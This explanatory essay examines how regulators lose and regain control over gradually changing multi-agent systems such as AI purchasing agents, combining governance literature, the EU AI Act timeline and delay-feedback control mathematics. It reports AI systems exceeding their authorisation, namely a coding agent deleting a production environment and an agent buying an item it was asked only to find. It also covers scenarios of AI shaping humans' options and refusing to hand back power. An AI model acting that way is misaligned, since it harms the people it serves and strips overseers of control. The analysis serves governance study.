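# Regaining control of a gradually changing multi-agent system once governance lags behind it

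## What does it mean for a system of many agents to slip out of control gradually?

A multi-agent system is a system whose behaviour results from many agents (people, organisations or software) acting on and responding to one another. For example, nobody directs the pedestrians on a busy pavement, but lanes form in each direction because most walkers follow the person in front. A system is socio-technical when its people, institutions and technology depend on one another. In a parcel delivery company, parcels arrive on time only if drivers, trucks, route plans and bonus rules work together. A complex adaptive system is a multi-agent system whose agents change their behaviour in response to the system and its rules. If a city council charges cars for entering the centre between eight and ten, for instance, some drivers leave home at seven and others park just outside the boundary, which soon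 creates a traffic pattern the council did not plan for.

Most systems that governments regulate fit all three descriptions, and rules for them take time to write. Governance lag is the time between a change in a system and the point when rules suited to that change take effect. When the change comes in small steps, people may notice late that the rules no longer fit, and may then struggle to regain the influence they had. Much of the recent writing on this problem concerns artificial intelligence, including work on gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in many small steps.

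### An example: purchasing agents

Suppose several thousand firms let AI agents, software that plans and acts over many steps with little supervision, buy their supplies. In January, each agent is only allowed to compare offers and recommend one. In February, the firms let it remember past deals. In March, they let it place orders of up to €1,000 without asking. Over the following months, they raise that limit, let the agent pick new suppliers, and connect it to the selling agents that suppliers now use. By December, the agents negotiate year-long contracts with one another, and each agent has a record of how its counterparts behaved before.

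A regulator oversees this market and revises its rules every January. The current edition was written when agents only made recommendations, and it requires a named employee to approve every purchase above a modest sum. Every firm complies, but since that edition took effect, the firms have extended their agents' memory or authority eleven times, and prices now depend on exchanges between agents that no employee reads.

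### What control consists of

Whether the regulator has lost control depends on how control is defined. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that even extensive discussions of losing control to AI tend to leave the word undefined. They define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. In this sense, nobody controls the sunrise, even though people want it to happen, because it would happen anyway. A lottery winner did not control the draw, because they could not win reliably.

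Control requires four things. Whoever sets the goals must be able to reset them when circumstances change. A working loop must connect sensing, deciding and intervening. The means of intervention must have enough capacity to handle whatever happens in the environment, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety in the 1950s. Any other agents that the work passes through must have goals that fit the overall goal well enough. Capacity includes timing. A thermostat that measures the temperature once a year will not keep a room comfortable, however powerful the heater. The regulator in the example has a similar problem. It may have the legal power to fine any firm in the market, but it adjusts its rules only once for every eleven or twelve changes in what it regulates.

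Someone can control a system in this sense without commanding every agent in it. A delivery company gets parcels delivered by setting routes and paying bonuses, without deciding how each driver takes a corner. Control is also relative to a particular goal and a particular party. The regulator can fully control whether every large purchase has a responsible employee but have no control over whether prices stay competitive, while each firm still controls its own costs.

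Some social theorists, such as Watson and Brezovec (2025), whom Chin and colleagues discuss, reject the vocabulary of control because they hold that outsiders can only perturb a social system. The reply is that the methods they recommend instead, such as observing how a system works and shaping its conditions, already count as control under the broader definition. That seems right, though it makes the dispute partly about words. The broader definition also leaves the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to the context and to whoever sets the goal, so a regulator that lowered its ambitions every year might appear to be in control throughout. Chin and colleagues partly guard against this by treating a drift towards worse goals as a failure in its own right, but one can detect that drift only by comparing the new goals with a higher aim that has not changed.

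It is even harder to say who would do the comparing for humanity as a whole. They write that humanity has "no defined locus of authority", no explicit objectives and no designed control loop; its goals emerge from culture, markets and competition between ideas. They do not conclude that control at this scale is impossible. Scientists detected that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover. This was a complete control loop without a single controller, but somebody had to assemble it. If the purchasing agents traded across borders, no single regulator would hold all the parts of such a loop.

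### Formal authority and effective control

The purchasing managers in the example still sign, so they keep formal authority, the recognised right to decide. But they have little effective control, which is the ability to make the decision count. A manager with 400 orders to approve in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read a contract, let alone to find out why the agent dropped a supplier. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) offers a usable test of control, which is whether the person has the time, information, incentives and engagement to contest the output. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that overseers who receive too many requests for approval may start to approve out of habit, which would leave them in the chain mainly to take the blame.

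Formal oversight can fail because people approve material without reviewing it or because a decision bypasses them, and a marketing campaign in South Korea reportedly involved both. Chin and colleagues, citing press reports, describe how Starbucks Korea promoted a "tank" tumbler in May 2026 on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. An AI tool had allegedly generated the slogan, which many Koreans took as mockery of their democracy movement. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval, but some signed without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. One campaign can't show how common such failures are.

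More time for review would not always help. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the research institute RAND, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes "agenda control", in which an AI system casts no vote but shapes the options that people see. Even with an hour to review each order, a purchasing manager could choose freely among the three suppliers on an agent's list but would have no say over a fourth that the agent left out. Effective control can also exist without formal authority. The company that sells the agents' software has no right to decide what anyone buys, yet one update could change the orders of thousands of firms.

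### Why a gradual loss differs from a sudden one

In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division, when given a routine bug to fix, deleted and rebuilt the production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, uses the case to show what can go wrong after deployment. This loss of control was hard to miss because it had a beginning, an end and an identifiable cause.

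In the purchasing market, no alarm goes off, because each month looks much like the month before. No single firm is responsible, because thousands of firms extended their agents' authority and each contributed a small part of the result. Every step was also defensible at the time. A firm that raised its limit from €1,000 to €2,000 could point to months of sensible orders, and if it had refused, it might have lost money to competitors who went ahead. Boudreaux says in the RAND interview that any one delegation may make perfect sense, while thousands or millions of them add up to a situation in which no human is really deciding anything. He adds that this loss of control might feel like a relief.

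Evidence that control slips away gradually comes mostly from reasoning and expert judgement. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 specialists, report that as agents prove useful, operators check their work less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually transfer authority they never meant to give. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent suspects that people will lose track of a complex system of millions of agents. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, note that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human agency.

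Slow change at least leaves time to act. The regulator had most of a year to step in, but it had no reason to look. Boudreaux suggests watching trends such as how often people override an AI recommendation, how long they have to decide and how many tasks one system handles. These measures are sensible, but they need interpretation. If managers overrode one order in ten in March and one in a thousand in December, the agents may have become better at buying, or the managers may have stopped reading the orders.

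### Deviation, bounded loss and strict loss

Losses of control also differ in severity. Bollinger and colleagues use a three-band scale that they credit to Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Apollo's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) had introduced it about seven months earlier. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. One example is when OpenAI's agent Operator bought an item for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option. "Bounded loss of control" covers great damage that people can contain, but only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict loss of control" is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be.

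Stix and colleagues based these bands on a review of 130 works. They found 40 scenarios of lost control, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They drew the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment. Eight of the 12 scenarios qualified as bounded loss, four as strict loss, and none as deviation.

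The scale is poorly suited to gradual loss of control. Its two axes are severity and persistence, which is how hard the harm is to interrupt. But the published scenarios contained too little information about persistence, so Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for both axes. Their graph therefore cannot show a harm that is slight at any moment but very hard to stop, which is how the purchasing market would look for most of the year. They also exclude human disempowerment because of its uncertain nature, though they acknowledge that loss of control can be a "creeping problem" whose start is hard to date. Bollinger and colleagues add time as a second dimension alongside severity, so that drift and growing dependence can count as loss of control without any single event.

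### Halt, steer, restore

Stix and colleagues compare interrupting a harm to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, and point out that this does not stand the fallen ones back up. People who speak of regaining control may mean halting a system, which stops further drift; steering it, which sets its direction again; or restoring it, which returns it to an earlier state. Steering comes closest to what Chin and colleagues mean by control. Definitions of lost control differ in which of these they include. One from the Institute for Security and Technology, which Bollinger and colleagues quote, refers to an operator who can no longer prevent or constrain unwanted outcomes or revert the system to a previous safe state. This covers halting and restoring but hardly addresses steering.

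Whether control can be regained depends on whether the goal is to halt the drift, steer the market or restore its earlier state. Suppose the regulator notices the problem in January. It can probably halt the drift by forbidding any further extension of the agents' authority, since firms can comply within days by locking a few settings. Steering is less certain. If the regulator wants small suppliers to win a fair share of orders again, it can require agents to invite two new bidders for every contract, but the agents may comply by inviting bidders who could never deliver, and the regulator will need several attempts. Restoring the market of the previous January may be impossible, because the firms have closed their purchasing departments, the buyers have found other work, and some suppliers who relied on personal contacts have shut down.

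These also have no fixed order of difficulty or value. A regulator that cannot stop foreign developers from improving the agents might still steer the market by making firms liable for what their agents sign. A successful halt may do little good if it leaves the market in a state where nobody understands the prices. Restoration would also bring back some things that perhaps nobody wants, such as slower and more expensive purchasing.

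### Grades of irreversibility

Calling a change irreversible can mean different things. Some changes are merely costly to reverse, and an actor able to undo them would pay to do so if it had to. A change is practically irreversible if people could undo it in principle, but only at a cost or over a time that no actor able to do it will accept. It is absolutely irreversible if no amount of money or time would undo it, as with extinction.

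How reversible the change is depends partly on who is acting. Any one firm may be able to afford to rehire its buyers. But if the agents save each firm five per cent of its spending, no firm will give that up while its rivals keep it, so the change is practically irreversible for firms acting alone. A regulator that could bind all of them at once might make it reversible again, though still costly. Reversing the change may also require a larger shift in conditions than the one that caused it, a property called hysteresis.

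In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might never recover lost agency: AI systems in charge would have to decide to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing systems embedded in many institutions would be costly and complex. People can remove embedded systems if they accept the expense, and they can relearn skills, though that may take longer than anyone will wait. Only a refusal to hand back power comes close to being absolutely irreversible, and it assumes that AI systems already hold the power and could keep it.

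In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply a similar standard for permanence. They argue that delegation alone does not make a loss of control permanent, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss is permanent only if no realistic means of restoring control remain. By that standard, the purchasing market in December is a long way from permanent loss, but some firms are closer to it than others. A firm that kept a few experienced buyers would find it expensive to take the work back, while one that kept none might find it practically impossible, even if both had delegated the same tasks on the same dates.

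## Why does governance fall behind, and how far?

In January, the regulator of the purchasing market could easily have limited the agents' authority, because the firms still employed their buyers, but nobody knew what harm the agents might do. By December, the harm was easier to describe, but the firms had organised their purchasing around the agents. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his argument that early on, people know too little about a technology's harmful effects to justify controlling it, and once those effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

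The pacing problem concerns how fast lawmakers act, whereas Collingridge's dilemma concerns what they know and what they can still change, and would remain even if they could pass a law overnight. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), the legal scholar Gary Marchant argues that technologies are accelerating while legislatures, agencies and courts are, if anything, slowing down. Some problems then fall under outdated rules and others under none. In *Toward the agile and comprehensive international governance of AI and robotics* (2019), Wallach and Marchant expect traditional regulation of AI to produce either no rules or bad ones, because any rules a government rushes through will soon be obsolete.

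Both statements describe tendencies that people sometimes escape. Collingridge himself suggested keeping several technical options open and preferring systems of many small units to ones that depend on a few large, specialised ones. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) traces the dilemma to assumptions about time, knowledge and the power of the actors involved, and questions all three. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that compares the dilemma with about forty years of experience, points out that a new technology often does harm in familiar ways. For example, chemists already know what a new engine's exhaust will do, even if the engine itself may surprise engineers. Governments still acted late in such cases, for instance by letting millions of dirty cars onto the roads before cleaning them up. But "control does catch up" if nature can absorb the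 damage in the meantime.

The same article counts AI among the harder cases, because the term covers many different activities and the risks depend heavily on how people use it. The purchasing agents are an example, since nothing in their software in January determined that firms would later close their purchasing departments.

### Where the time goes

A government has to notice a change, decide to act, and then write, enforce and later revise a rule, and it can lose time at every stage. Noticing is slow partly because an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to come later and be spread thinly across everyone. Noticing takes even longer when a change bypasses lawmakers. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's argument that a technology's design also regulates behaviour, and may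 do so without legislators examining it. If the company that sells the purchasing agents made automatic contract renewal the default, thousands of firms would change how they buy without any public debate.

Knowing about a problem does not guarantee a decision. Scientists have understood the basic mechanism of climate change for more than a century, and had confirmed that it could matter two or three decades before climate change reached the policy agenda. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes most of the supposed scientific controversy since then to interests that opposed controls.

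Writing rules takes time because procedures accumulate. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how US agencies must analyse costs and benefits, pass executive review, and prepare for lawsuits before they issue a rule. Their lawyers can veto or reshape a draft based on how they think a judge might react. Legal scholars call this buildup of procedure ossification, though they still dispute how much it slows agencies down. Some agencies respond by issuing informal guidance, which is quicker but less accountable.

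Enforcement adds further delay. In 2001, a US appeals court ruled on Microsoft's conduct from about six years earlier and remarked that six years seemed like an eternity in the computer industry. Reuel and Undheim (2024) observe in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* that policymakers often leave a law unchanged for five to ten years after writing it, or never revise it.

A rule that nobody revises can also reach too far. Dickinson gives the example of a US anti-hacking law from the 1980s. In 2021, the Supreme Court considered whether a police officer had broken it by searching a number-plate database for personal reasons, which his department's policy did not allow. The government argued that he had, but the Court disagreed by six votes to three, partly because the government's reading would have made criminals of people who embellish their online dating profiles. Lower courts had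 disagreed about the question for years.

"Lag" covers several faults. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, distinguishes four: a new activity may need a rule that does not exist, people may be unsure whether an old rule applies, the old rule may cover too much or too little, or it may rest on a premise that is no longer true. The purchasing regulator's main problem is the last of these, because its approval rule assumes that the named employee still reads each order.

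Bennett Moses also points out that many inventions need no legal response. The electric can opener saved time without making any law inadequate. Of the eleven extensions in the purchasing market, perhaps only three, including the freedom to choose suppliers, required a different rule. Counting all eleven would exaggerate how far the regulator had fallen behind.

### How one could measure the lag

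Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, proposes a more careful way to count. Liu separates three delays in governing embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that use AI to act in the physical world. Observational lag lasts until the authorities can reliably see where firms use such machines and how work has changed. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response. Distributive lag is the time from a measurable effect on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of support for the people affected. Observational lag corresponds to noticing, and institutional lag covers deciding and much of writing. Distributive lag concerns whether people who lose from the change get help in time, which the five stages leave out.

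The observational part of the lag can be long because statistics can miss changes in how people work. When mobile robots take over carrying goods in a warehouse, the workers go on picking, packing and checking. Employment statistics still show the same jobs, even though the workers' tasks, pace and hours may have changed. Robot density, which averaged 177 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide in 2024, also doesn't show which tasks the robots took over or whether general AI models run them.

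For each lag, Liu suggests indicators:

- **Observational:** how often firms report, how late the reports arrive, and what share of deployments they cover.
- **Institutional:** how long it takes to get from a verified signal to a regulatory review, retraining or action on competition.
- **Distributive:** how long affected workers or regions wait for support after the effects become measurable.

A response ends the institutional lag only if it changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review, activates a funded programme or delivers material help. Ministers' speeches and preliminary consultations do not count. Coverage matters as much as speed, because an agency that reacted within a month to every deployment it saw would still lag badly if it saw only one in ten.

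Liu also sketches a trigger for action, in which authorities might review a warehouse operator if its autonomous systems' operating hours rose by more than 20 per cent within a year while workers' hours in the affected tasks fell by more than 10 per cent. He calls these thresholds illustrative and has not validated them. He offers a framework and no measurements, so he does not show how long the lag is in any sector or how much harm it causes. He also acknowledges that data on robots with general AI models remain thin. His claim that governance lag is the "biggest risk" therefore rests on a plausible argument that lag determines whether people can detect and reduce other harms before they become entrenched.

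### The arithmetic of a constant lag

A delay in months does not reveal how badly the rules fit, because that also depends on how fast the system changes. Suppose some measure of the system, S, doubles every T months, and the rules in force fit its state L months ago. Then

S(t) / S(t − L) = 2^(L/T)

If T is 4 and L is 24, the system has doubled six times and is now 64 times as large as the system the rules were written for.

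In the purchasing market, S might be the number of contracts a day that agents conclude without anyone reading them. If the rules suit 100 contracts a day, the market now has 6,400. Suppose the regulator keeps revising the rules but always stays exactly 24 months behind. Four months later, its rules suit 200 contracts a day and the market has 12,800. The ratio is still 64, but the absolute gap has grown from 6,300 to 12,600. A regulator with a fixed staff would fall further behind its workload every month, while one that collected a fee on every contract might cope, since its budget would grow with the market.

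With steady doubling, the ratio grows only if the lag L grows or the doubling time T shrinks. Four more months of lag would double the ratio from 64 to 128, while a doubling time of three months instead of four would raise it from 64 to 256. A constant lag assumes a fairly diligent regulator. If nobody revises the rules, L grows by a month every month and the ratio doubles every T months.

The formula assumes exponential growth, which never lasts forever, and it matters only for rules whose fit depends on the quantity that is growing. As the number of contracts grows, a rule that a human must read every one fails much sooner than a ban on bribing suppliers. The ban makes as much sense for 6,400 contracts as for 100, although it becomes harder to enforce.

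### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence, allows an estimate of L with real dates.

| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains powers to enforce those duties | 63 |
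| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring (originally August 2026) | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (originally August 2027) | 87 |

The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. Foundation models, large models that other companies adapt to many purposes, fit poorly into this scheme because they have no particular use on their own. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the negotiations, and legislators added provisions for such models. Reuel and Undheim suggest that if foundation models had become popular after the Act became law, it might have been largely ineffective for them. The slow procedure thus helped by accident, because legislators still had time to correct the text.

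The length of the lag depends on the starting date. Governance lag begins when the system changes, though the date of the law's proposal is a convenient substitute. If the change was ChatGPT's release, duties for general-purpose models followed after 32 months and powers to enforce them after 44. If the change came earlier, with the models that preceded ChatGPT, the lag was longer.

### Task horizons

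These delays can be compared with the doubling time of AI capability. The best-known estimate comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It tracks the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months over 2019–2025. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gave 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires success 80 per cent of the time.

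Small differences between these estimates change the result a lot, because T is in the exponent. With a lag of 24 months, a doubling time of seven months gives a factor of about 11, four months gives 64, and 89 days gives almost 300. Comparing the horizons of two models directly avoids the need to estimate T. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 while the EU was negotiating the Act, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in METR's January table. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The horizon grew more than 250-fold before the Commission could enforce any of the Act's duties on general-purpose models.

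However, a task horizon shows what a model can do in a test, mostly on software tasks, and not what people allow it to do, so it does not measure loss of control. A firm could use a model with a 16-hour horizon only to recommend suppliers, leaving the final decision to its managers. A much weaker agent that places orders for thousands of firms might do more to reduce human control over prices. Better models might even help the regulator, for example by reading contracts that its staff have no time for. METR also considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A 64-fold increase in horizon would mean only that models can handle tasks 64 times as long as when the rules fitted. The trends that Boudreaux suggests watching, such as override rates, bear more directly on control.

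### Does new technology need new law?

Dickinson would reject much of this worry because he thinks general law already covers most new cases. His clearest example is defamation. If a chatbot falsely states that a mayor went to prison for bribery, a court can decide the case without a statute about chatbots. US defamation law applies when a defendant is at fault for publishing a false and damaging statement, and it has never required a human author. A company that knew about the error and kept publishing it could therefore be liable.

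He also prefers standards to detailed rules where technology changes quickly. A speed limit of 50 is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, which leaves the details to whoever later judges the case. If the purchasing regulator had required firms to take reasonable care over what they buy, the same words would have applied in January and December, and L would be close to zero on paper.

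Part of the delay would move from writing rules to enforcing them. A court would have to decide what reasonable care means for a firm with purchasing agents, and it could do so only after someone had suffered harm, sued and gathered evidence. Dickinson accepts that ordinary liability comes under strain when the cause of an accident lies inside an opaque algorithm, and he mentions liability without proof of fault as one option. That would help a pedestrian injured by a self-driving car more than a small supplier that gradually lost its orders because thousands of agents had learned to prefer its larger rivals. The supplier could hardly say which firm had wronged it, and possibly none had.

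Existing institutions can also stretch their powers without new legislation. Wallach and Marchant (2018), in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, give the example of the US Federal Trade Commission, which has long had authority to act against deceptive business practices. It came to treat a company's failure to keep its public commitments as deception, so a voluntary code can become enforceable once a company promises to follow it. Insurers can have a similar effect by making good risk management a condition of cover. These routes are quicker than legislation, but they depend on companies making such promises or needing insurance.

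The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, roughly the estimated figure for GPT-4. Article 51(3) tells the Commission to amend this threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and to do so by a delegated act, which does not require a new statute. The Act is therefore more adaptable than Reuel and Undheim suggest when they object that algorithms may become more efficient and that the final text has no provision for updating the threshold. But the Commission still has to notice that the number is out of date, and a new number would not help much if computing power turned out to be a poor guide to risk. Bennett Moses makes a related point about technology-neutral drafting, which means wording statutes so that they do not depend on a particular technology. She argues that no wording can keep a statute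 fair and effective through every later change, so agencies, courts and law reform bodies have to keep adapting the law.

Some lag comes from political decisions more than from slowness. In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, which had been law for almost two years, by 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for regulated products. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, so slow work elsewhere contributed to the delay. But legislators chose the new dates and could have kept the old ones, so calling the postponement a pacing problem would wrongly suggest that it was unavoidable.

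Such a decision can be sensible, because early rules are sometimes worse than late ones. Dickinson recalls a New York law that barred women from working as lift operators before seven in the morning. Liu's indicators might show the same number of months for a regulator that waited for better evidence and one that failed to look. The two differ in whether they knew about the change and had the means to act. Even a well-informed decision to wait has the drawback that Collingridge described. If the purchasing regulator had spotted the problem in March and waited until December for proof, it would have learned a lot about the agents, but the firms would have kept dismissing the buyers who could have replaced the agents.

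## How fast must rules be revised to keep or regain control?

The delay the purchasing regulator can tolerate depends on how fast the market changes and how strongly the regulator responds. Engineers study this relationship in feedback control, which means measuring how far a system is from where it should be, acting to reduce the difference, and measuring again.

Delayed feedback can cause overcorrection. If a shower takes ten seconds to respond to the tap, a bather who finds the water cold may keep turning towards hot until it scalds them, then turn back so far that it is too cold again. Smaller turns and longer waits would solve the problem, because the water doesn't get colder while the bather waits. Waiting is riskier in a market where agents take over more decisions every month, because the deviation grows in the meantime.

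### The simplest model of late correction

Let x be the deviation from what the regulator wants, such as the number of contracts a day beyond what managers can properly read. Left alone, x grows at a rate a. The regulator pushes it down with strength k, but its measures respond to the deviation as it was τ months ago, because collecting figures, deciding and enforcing all take time. The rate at which x changes is then

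x'(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

If the excess doubles every four months, a is ln 2 / 4, or about 0.173 per month. If k is 0.3, the regulator's measures remove 30 contracts per month for every 100 excess contracts in the old figures.

Without delay, the equation becomes x' = (a − k)·x, so the excess shrinks whenever k is larger than a, meaning the regulator removes excess contracts faster than new ones appear.

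With delay, there is a second condition. Control begins to fail at the point where the deviation neither grows nor dies out but swings back and forth forever at some frequency ω. Putting x = e^(iωt) into the equation gives iω = a − k·e^(−iωτ), which splits into a real and an imaginary part:

k·cos(ωτ) = a and k·sin(ωτ) = ω

Squaring and adding the two gives ω = √(k² − a²), and the first then gives the delay at which the endless swinging starts. The deviation dies out only if

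k > a and τ < arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)

The limit on τ is largest when k barely exceeds a, where it approaches 1/a, and it falls towards zero as k rises. So once aτ reaches 1, no strength of correction works. Kunisch and Rodrigues prove the same limit for the same equation in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025), where they use the equation as a simple test case for processes such as the spread of heat.

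### How long is too long

Because a equals ln 2 divided by the doubling time, the longest tolerable delay is 1.44 doubling times. That is 5.8 months if the deviation doubles every four months and 17.3 months if it doubles every twelve. A regulator with a 24-month delay could control only a deviation that takes about 17 months or more to double.

τ is the delay of a control loop that already runs. The EU's powers to enforce its duties on model providers came 44 months after ChatGPT's release, but the EU spent most of that time building such a loop, so the 44 months are not a value of τ. Slow legislation can still allow fast correction if legislators delegate the adjustments. Once a law allows an agency to change a limit by public notice, the next correction may take weeks.

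Close to the limit, the regulator also has to get the strength of its correction almost exactly right. At aτ = 0.5, a delay of 2.9 months with a four-month doubling time, k can lie between 1 and 2.54 times a, so the regulator may remove 17 to 44 contracts a month for every 100 in excess. At aτ = 0.9, a delay of 5.2 months, the range shrinks to between 1 and 1.17 times a, or 17 to 20 contracts. The excess outgrows a correction below this range, while a correction above it causes swings that get larger each time. The regulator keeps cutting at a rate based on old figures after most of the excess has gone, so managers read orders unnecessarily, and then it relaxes the rules for too long.

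A regulator that is losing control can therefore make things worse by getting tougher without getting faster. This can happen even when the deviation would not grow on its own. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) models a population whose members can conform or behave "radically", which pays better but carries a risk of punishment. An institution sets that risk using old information. Near the point where reward and expected punishment balance, a is zero, and the condition above reduces to kτ < π/2. A gentle enough correction is then stable for any given delay, but a sharper one tolerates less delay. Itkin simulated 240 learning agents with a fixed delay of 15 steps. Radicals exceeded 40 per cent of the population at some point in the second half of the run in 16 per cent of runs when the institution responded gradually, and in 64 per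 cent when it responded abruptly. The swings in their numbers stayed bounded.

The effect of delay depended strongly on the type of agent. Agents that exploited every lull in enforcement were stable in all runs without delay, but 96 per cent of their runs ran away at a delay of eight steps. For agents that learned from past punishments, 66 per cent of runs ran away at a delay of 20 steps, and for agents that ignored the institution, none ever did. If this carried over to the purchasing market, agents that remember last year's fines would be easier to regulate after a delay than agents that watch only this week's inspections. Whether it would carry over is very uncertain. The learning agents were often unsteady even without delay, and Itkin cites another class of models in which delay does not destabilise anything.

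### Stale figures and rare revisions

The equation assumes that the regulator adjusts its measures continuously, using old figures, but the purchasing regulator revises its rules only once a year. Suppose it bases each revision on fresh figures, and the excess doubles every four months. Without correction, the excess would grow eightfold by the next January. With a constant correction throughout the year, next January's excess is (8 − 7k/a) times this January's, so it shrinks if k is between 1 and 1.29 times a. Annual revision can therefore work in this model if k stays in that narrow range, even though twelve months is more than twice the 5.8-month limit. However, a problem that first appeared in February would still grow almost sevenfold before the regulator responded.

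If the regulator instead bases each revision on the figures from the previous one, no value of k works with annual revision. The interval between revisions then has to be shorter than one doubling time, which is four months here. Using old figures is therefore more harmful than revising rarely, so a regulator that can fund only one improvement should probably choose better reporting over more staff to draft rules.

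### How the limits compare with control theory

The limit of 1.44 doubling times applies to a regulator that responds in proportion to a single, old measurement. A more sophisticated regulator could also use the trend and the record of its own earlier measures. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) cites a proof that, for a system with one tendency that grows at rate a, the best linear controller can tolerate a delay of up to 2/a if it must also work for every shorter delay. That doubles the available time to about 2.9 doubling times.

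However, a stable loop can still turn small disturbances into large swings before they fade. *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled* (Casella, 2020) uses a stricter standard than stability, under which the loop may not amplify any disturbance more than twofold. To meet it, the delay must stay below 0.225 doubling times.

| Doubling time | Proportional correction, stable | Best linear controller, stable | Linear control with a safety margin |
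|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5.8 months | 11.5 months | 0.9 months |
| 12 months | 17.3 months | 34.6 months | 2.7 months |
| 24 months | 34.6 months | 69.2 months | 5.4 months |

If the deviation doubles every four months, a regulator that wants a safety margin has less than a month to act. This illustrates how delay and growth interact, but nobody has calibrated the equation to a society. The equation treats the deviation as one number, assumes a constant growth rate and delay, and leaves out everything people do in anticipation of a rule. Itkin describes his own, somewhat richer equation as "a caricature, not a forecast".

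Epidemics come closest to a real test of the model, because both the doubling time and the delay can be measured. *Challenges in control of Covid-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2020) estimated from European data that cases initially doubled about every three days, and that the effect of a measure typically became visible only nine days after the measure began. After the United Kingdom asked people with symptoms to isolate in March 2020, daily confirmed cases rose roughly eightfold before growth slowed. In the model's terms, aτ was about 2.1, twice the value at which proportional correction becomes impossible.

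Yet lockdowns did bring the first wave down, because they did not try to match the response to the latest figures. Casella distinguishes between mitigation and suppression. In mitigation, a government tightens and loosens restrictions to keep infections at a level hospitals can handle. In suppression, it imposes restrictions strong enough to make the number of infections fall. Mitigation needs a fast feedback loop, and by Casella's estimate it was likely to be difficult or impossible if each infected person infected more than about 1.1 others. Suppression changes the sign of a, after which the deviation shrinks by itself and late figures do much less harm.

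The same probably holds for other systems. If so, a late regulator may still be able to stop a process it can no longer steer, but it has to act early because the consequences keep growing after the decision. In Casella's model of the first wave, active cases peaked at eight times the number reported at lockdown in Italy and ten times in France. If hospitals can cope with 8,000 cases and the factor is eight, the government must act at 1,000, when the wards still look quiet. A lockdown also affected almost everyone at once and brought results within weeks. The purchasing regulator could forbid further extensions of the agents' authority, but that would only set *a* to zero. To reduce the excess, it would have to take authority away from agents that firms already depend on.

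### Slowing the system instead

The limit depends on a and τ only through their product, so halving the growth rate helps stability as much as halving the delay. If the excess doubles every four months and the regulator takes eight months to respond, aτ is 1.39 and proportional correction fails. Cutting the delay to four months lowers aτ to 0.69, and correction then works for any k between a and about 1.67a. The regulator can also lower aτ to 0.69 without changing its own procedures, by making firms wait between extensions of an agent's authority so that the excess doubles only every eight months.

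Faster rule-making costs the regulator money and may produce worse rules, while a waiting period costs firms the savings they would have made in the meantime. Firms with foreign competitors will object more strongly to waiting. Faster rule-making also requires the regulator to act quickly again and again, whereas a waiting period needs only one decision in advance. The circuit breakers that pause stock markets after a sharp fall work on the same principle.

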